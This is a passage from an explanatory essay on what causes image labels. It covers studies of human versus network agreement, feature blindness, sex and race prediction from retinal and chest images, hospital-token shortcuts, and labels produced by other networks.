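| 17 further robust networks, on all the pictures | 67.3% on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2% | 81.3% between two participants |

In the first row, none of the four networks scored far above the others. Their average of about 50% doesn't show that they did badly, because the method guarantees it. The two networks being compared disagreed about every picture, and participants had to choose between them, so the two levels of agreement always add up to 100%. A single network could still have scored far above the others if it had matched people's preferences. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, and the favoured network reached 85.5% to 87.9%.

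The 17 further networks provide stronger evidence because the researchers did not use them to make or select the pictures. Their agreement with participants was not constrained to be near 50%, but they still agreed with a participant 14.0 percentage points less often than another participant did (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Networks that were harder to fool did not agree with people noticeably more often. The original four did about as well as the 17 on pictures made to divide other networks, with 64.6% to 72.0% agreement.

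Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to networks. The 17 resemble the original four in design and training, so pictures that divide those four are probably hard for them too. Nobody searched for pictures that divide people, and a set chosen that way would presumably have lowered the 81.3%. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) comes closer to such a search. It used pictures near networks' category boundaries, such as a cross between a frog and a turtle, to bring out differences between viewers, and then tried to steer particular people towards one answer. People took longer to judge the pictures that divided opinion more.

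The results of Reznik and colleagues are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near the training photographs, so it does not directly determine where the boundaries between classes should fall for images further away. A robust network may therefore respond to many of the features that people use but combine them differently. To reproduce people's labels, it would need to do more than ignore patterns that have no effect on people.

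### Visible patterns that people do not learn

People ignore some predictive features that they can see clearly, though limited eyesight may explain why they ignore a change of two brightness steps. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and networks to sort invented objects, made of coloured patches, into five categories. In most experiments, each category had its own overall shape and a second clue, such as a segment of a particular colour or a patch of a particular colour in a fixed place. In some versions, all the training pictures contained the second clue but only 80% contained the shape.

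People still learned the shape. When the researchers tested them on pictures with only the second clue, those who had trained with a distinctive patch, segment colour or patch size scored between 18% and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The network came to rely almost entirely on the second clue, even when earlier training had given it a preference for shape.

Competition from shape was only part of the explanation. In another experiment the pictures had no consistent shape, so people could learn the categories only from the one remaining clue. They scored 98.7% when that clue was the colour of the whole figure and 52.4% when it was the size of the patches. They again did no better than guessing when it was the colour of one segment (21.5%) or the position of one patch (17.5%), although the network learned all four clues.

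Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants which clue to use, showed them two examples, lengthened each presentation from one second to three, and raised the possible bonus. People still failed with the single segment and the single patch. The researchers suggest that the main difficulty was extracting the clue's value from each picture and remembering which category it went with, rather than finding the clue. The experiment rules out a large influence, but with only ten people in each group, it would probably have missed one as small as the 2 points in the omelette comparison.

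A feature can therefore have little or no effect on people's answers although it is visible, predictive and known to them.

People also differ in which features they rely on. When the colour of the whole figure and its shape were equally reliable clues, 13 of 25 participants relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape, so changing the colour would alter only some people's answers. In the group for whom colour was the more reliable clue, 18 of 25 relied on it. Experience can evidently change which features cause a person's answers, at least for simple features such as overall colour.

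In these tasks, the experimenters' rule determined the correct category, regardless of what participants answered. The network that relied on a single patch therefore labeled the images correctly using a feature that people could not learn to use.

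## Labels not made by looking: biopsies, patient records and other networks

Many medical images get their labels from a laboratory, a patient's file or a questionnaire rather than from someone's judgment of the image. In the mole example from Castro and colleagues, predicting the biopsy result is anticausal because the disease changes how the mole looks, while predicting the dermatologist's visual rating is causal.

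Smoothing the mole's ragged border in the photograph could change the rating but not the biopsy result. Removing a faint speckle left by the camera would probably change neither. When the label is the biopsy result, the intervention test therefore doesn't distinguish the border from the speckle, even though only the border is a sign of cancer.

Human perception still shapes a dataset with biopsy labels, because doctors order a biopsy only when a mole looks suspicious. As Castro and colleagues point out, the biopsied moles are not typical of moles in general. Suppose 1,000 moles include 40 melanomas, and 38 of the melanomas and 62 of the harmless moles have a ragged border. If doctors biopsy only the moles with ragged borders, and all of them, the dataset will contain 100 moles, including 38 melanomas. A ragged border is a good sign of melanoma among all 1,000 moles, but it predicts nothing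 in the dataset because every mole there has one. A network trained on those 100 has to rely on other differences, perhaps ones that dermatologists do not notice.

Radiology reports are harder to classify because, as Castro and colleagues note, blood tests may have mattered more to the report than the X-ray did. Like the rustling tree in the bar example, a blood test carries information about the patient to the report without passing through the image. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia if and only if the blood test shows an infection, and a shadow appears on the lungs of most infected patients and few others. The shadow predicts the diagnosis well, but erasing it from the X-ray would change no reports. Most radiologists presumably use both sources, so erasing the shadow would change some of their reports.

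Castro and colleagues also consider an expert whose visual diagnoses nearly always match the biopsy. They ask whether these diagnoses could stand in for the true one, which would make the task anticausal, and say that there may not always be a single correct answer. The intervention test can still identify what caused the labels, since smoothing the border could change the expert's diagnosis even if the expert had always agreed with the laboratory before. But it would be hard to tell from the labels alone whether they came from the expert or the biopsy, as it is with digits when writer and reader nearly always agree.

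### Sex from photographs of the retina

Networks trained on labels from patient records can predict things that specialists cannot see in the image. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. Its networks predicted recorded sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, both for 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank and for 999 new patients from EyePACS. The AUC is the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen man's photograph higher for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

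The UK Biobank photographs all came from one model of camera, so differences between camera models cannot explain the result there. The signal is probably in the eye itself. To find it, Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps with smaller networks and showed them to three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the maps were meant to explain. The ophthalmologists found that 78% of the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71% highlighted blood vessels. A heatmap shows where a network responds but not which feature it responds to, and the smaller networks may have used different features from the main ones.

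In a 2020 letter about *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then reached an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many training photographs (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021).

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for differences between male and female eyes that people could measure. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes, then examined its heatmaps, along with photographs altered to strengthen its "male" or "female" response. The altered photographs suggested that the network associated men with more prominent blood vessels and optic discs. The researchers turned these impressions into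 14 specific hypotheses and tested them on 100 new photographs. They then tested the nine that passed on 400 more.

The tests supported five differences. Men's eyes had more vessel branches and branching points, a greater total vessel length, more vessel coverage in one quadrant, and a darker ring around the optic disc. These are real differences between the two groups of photographs, but the tests did not show how much the network relied on each.

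Delavari and colleagues also showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the man's eye in each pair. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, they scored 65.9%, and 31 people with no experience with such images reached 66.2%. The score on this task estimates the same quantity as an AUC, so the trained ophthalmologists did about as well as the researchers' own network, whose AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They still scored far below the AUC of 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues had reported.

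No feature of these photographs causes the label, because editing a photograph does not change the patient's recorded sex. People also did not seem to use these features before the training session. Neither fact is a reason to object to a network that relies on them, since its task is to predict sex and the features seem to be there because men's and women's eyes differ. Calling the features "non-causal" is accurate if the word means only "not used by human perception", but it is not a criticism. It also stopped being accurate for some of them when people learned to use them within a quarter of an hour, although the photographs and labels had not changed.

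Later work has not fully explained how networks predict sex from retinal photographs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, severity and long-term blood sugar, so that these could reveal little about sex. Two networks still reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75 with only 2,071 training photographs. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) found that women's retinas were thinner even after adjusting for the length of the eye, but found no sex difference in the density of blood flow within the macula, the central part of the retina. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the specific features behind the predictions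 as elusive.

### Recorded race from X-rays

The evidence about race is less clear. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, not a biological category. Their three collections of chest X-rays covered about 209,000 patients. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94–0.99 on new images from the training collection and 0.96–0.98 on images from the other collections. Radiologists generally believe they cannot identify a patient's race from such images.

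Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations by giving models only some of the information:

| Information available to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

They also filtered out all but the finest detail in the X-rays, and the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. One ninth of the picture was usually enough to predict race almost as accurately as the whole. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment also did well, which counts against differences between hospitals or machines as the main explanation. The researchers could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

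Other researchers have since found possible cues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the cue might be the number of pixels at each level of grey, regardless of their position. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that these counts alone are enough to identify race. It also describes technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray beam enters the chest, as major contributors.

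The beam's direction can be only a weak cue by itself. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that the beam entered from the back in 31.1% of X-rays of Black patients and 24.1% of those of White patients. With equal numbers of each, guessing "Black" when the beam entered from the back and "White" otherwise would be right 53.5% of the time. The study also used generated images to find other cues, including more conspicuous bones, a lower collarbone relative to the top of the lungs, and a difference in upper lung volume. The researchers know of no racial difference in lung volume itself and suspect social and environmental factors.

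In other kinds of scan, the cues seem to lie outside the organ being examined or in how the data were assembled. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) trained networks to predict race from MRI scans of the heart. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers cropped the scans tightly around the heart. The lost cues could have been in other parts of the body, such as fat under the skin, or in traces of the scanning process. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, at other institutions. The study attributes the predictions of race to other characteristics that differed between the groups.

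These results may have different explanations, because the scans differ and race is not a single physical property. Ancestry may affect both how people identify and how dense their bones are. Where people live may affect their lungs, and which hospital they attend may affect the image. We cannot infer from radiologists not using these cues whether a given cue reflects the patient's body or the imaging process.

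### A token in the corner of the X-ray

Some predictive features are faults even when the label does not come from looking. Bell and Wang discuss a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Heatmaps showed that a network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated which hospital had taken the X-ray and therefore how common pneumonia was among its patients. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (2025) describes a study in which networks trained on data from three hospital systems detected pneumonia far better in X-rays from the systems they had trained on than in those from elsewhere.

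Suppose a laboratory confirms pneumonia in 300 of 1,000 patients at one hospital and in 20 of 1,000 at another. A network that only distinguishes the two hospitals' tokens would score every patient at the first hospital above every patient at the second. Its AUC would be about 0.76 across all 2,000 patients, although it had learned nothing about lungs, and 0.5 within either hospital.

Neither the token nor a cloudy patch on the lung causes the laboratory's result, so the intervention test cannot distinguish them. We can distinguish them by asking what would change each feature:

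- If the same patient had not had pneumonia but the hospital had taken the X-ray in the same way, the patch would be missing and the token would still be there.
- If another hospital had taken the X-ray of the same patient in the same condition, the patch would still be there and the token would be in a different position.

The condition causes the patch, while the token comes from how somebody took the image. Castro and colleagues include both kinds of effect in their diagrams by adding the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The disease changes the anatomy, and the image is an imperfect measurement of that anatomy that also depends on the scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol. When the label is a fact about the animal, the same distinction separates a cow's outline from a compression trace without referring to what people can see.

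The distinction can be hard to apply because a patient's condition may influence how staff take the image. Hospitals often use a portable machine for patients who are too ill to stand, so traces of that machine in the image may be effects of the illness. But the illness causes these traces through a staff decision, not through the lungs. Staff would mostly learn what they already knew from a network that relied on the traces, and its predictions would get worse if the hospital started using the portable machine for everyone. For most medical purposes, a useful feature therefore has to depend on the condition through its effects on the patient's body.

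Even this does not guarantee that the feature will stay predictive. A disease can affect the body differently in different groups of patients, which Castro and colleagues call "manifestation shift". Conversely, a scanner trace can remain predictive for years if a hospital keeps the same patients and equipment. Castro and colleagues also describe how the two kinds of effect can mix. If researchers collect prostate scans of younger men on a high-resolution scanner and add scans of older men from an ordinary one, a network may learn to predict cancer from image quality.

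Whether a feature is a fault also depends on the label. A difference in bone density might help predict recorded race, but a network that inferred race from it and adjusted a pneumonia diagnosis accordingly would be relying on something other than the lungs. A network may be able to recognise race without doing this. Gichoya and colleagues think diagnostic networks appear to use this ability. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, however, cites evidence that racial differences in diagnostic performance tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. By contrast, *RadDiff* (2026) describes a network that missed disease in Asian patients more often than in White patients and attributes this to contextual cues in the X-rays.

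### When a network supplies the labels

A network can also replace the annotator. In distillation, researchers train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger, network. In pseudo-labelling, a network labels unlabelled pictures, and researchers use its more confident answers for further training. Networks can also write captions for pictures whose captions are missing or poor. Some human labels also come partly from networks, because the annotators who corrected ImageNet for Volkov and colleagues could see suggestions from several networks.

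When a network labels the images, any pattern that changes its output is a cause of the label, whether or not people can see it. Suppose the network labels a picture "cow" when h + 50t is greater than 0, and "camel" otherwise. Here h measures how cow-like the visible shape is, from −1 to 1, and t is the strength of a texture too faint for people to see, from −0.01 to 0.01. A picture with h = 0.2 and t = 0.002 has a total of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its label is "cow". Changing t to −0.008 makes the total 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and the label "camel", although people would answer "cow" for both versions.

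A second network trained on these labels would predict them more accurately if it used the texture. If h and t are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, the texture outweighs the shape in a quarter of the pictures and favors the opposite label in half of those. A network that used only the shape would therefore get one label in eight wrong. Anyone who thinks networks should rely on causes of the label would have to recommend using the invisible texture.

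If an attacker reversed the texture and the second network switched from "cow" to "camel", the first network would switch too, so the second network would still be predicting its annotator's answer correctly. People would call the answer wrong because they wanted to know about the animal, but they would be objecting to the choice of annotator.

Like the green background in Wallace's experiment with wrong labels, the texture may have only correlated with people's answers in the first network's training data, and become a cause of the labels only when that network labelled new pictures.

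What counts as a cause also depends on which part of the network's output researchers store as the label. In distillation, they often store the network's scores, not just its chosen class. If the stored label is the total h + 50t, changing t by 0.001 always changes the label by 0.05, even when the chosen class stays "cow". Nearly every pattern the network responds to would then affect every label slightly.

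In pseudo-labelling, the texture can also affect which pictures get a label. Suppose researchers keep only pictures whose total is above 0.6 or below −0.6. A picture with h = 0.5 and t = 0.004 has a total of 0.7 and enters the training set. Without the texture, its total would be 0.5 and the researchers would leave it out, even though its shape would still indicate a cow.

The intervention test is much easier to run on a network than on people. A network does not get tired or remember the previous version of a picture, and many networks always give the same output for the same input. Two runs can therefore reveal an effect that would take thousands of human answers to detect. However, the result applies only to that network. A newer version trained on the same data might respond to a different texture.

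### Captions from the web

Captions that people write for their own pictures are a mixed case, because the writers often know things the picture doesn't show. An owner who captioned a photograph "my whippet" would probably have written the same words even if someone had first edited the dog to look like a greyhound, so the dog's visible shape predicts the word "whippet" without causing it.

A stranger who captions the same photograph for a picture library has only the pixels, and might write "thin grey dog on a sofa". Changing the dog's colour would change that caption. Sometimes the words come first, as when an editor writes a headline about dog shows and then searches for a photograph to go with it. A collection of web pictures can include all three kinds of caption, and the text may not show which kind each caption is.

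Even within one caption, different parts can have different causes. In "Our team winning the cup in the rain", the writer may have mentioned the rain only because they saw it in the photograph, but would have known about the cup anyway. Erasing the rain from the photograph might remove "in the rain" and leave the rest of the caption unchanged.

This matters for the camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues found in web pictures, where captions about football went with longer lenses. If the photographer was at the match and wrote the caption, neither the lens trace nor the ball in the picture need have caused the word "football". The ball is still an effect of the match, while the lens trace is an effect of how the photographer took the picture. Removing the ball and asking new people for captions would only show what causes the answers of people who were not at the match.
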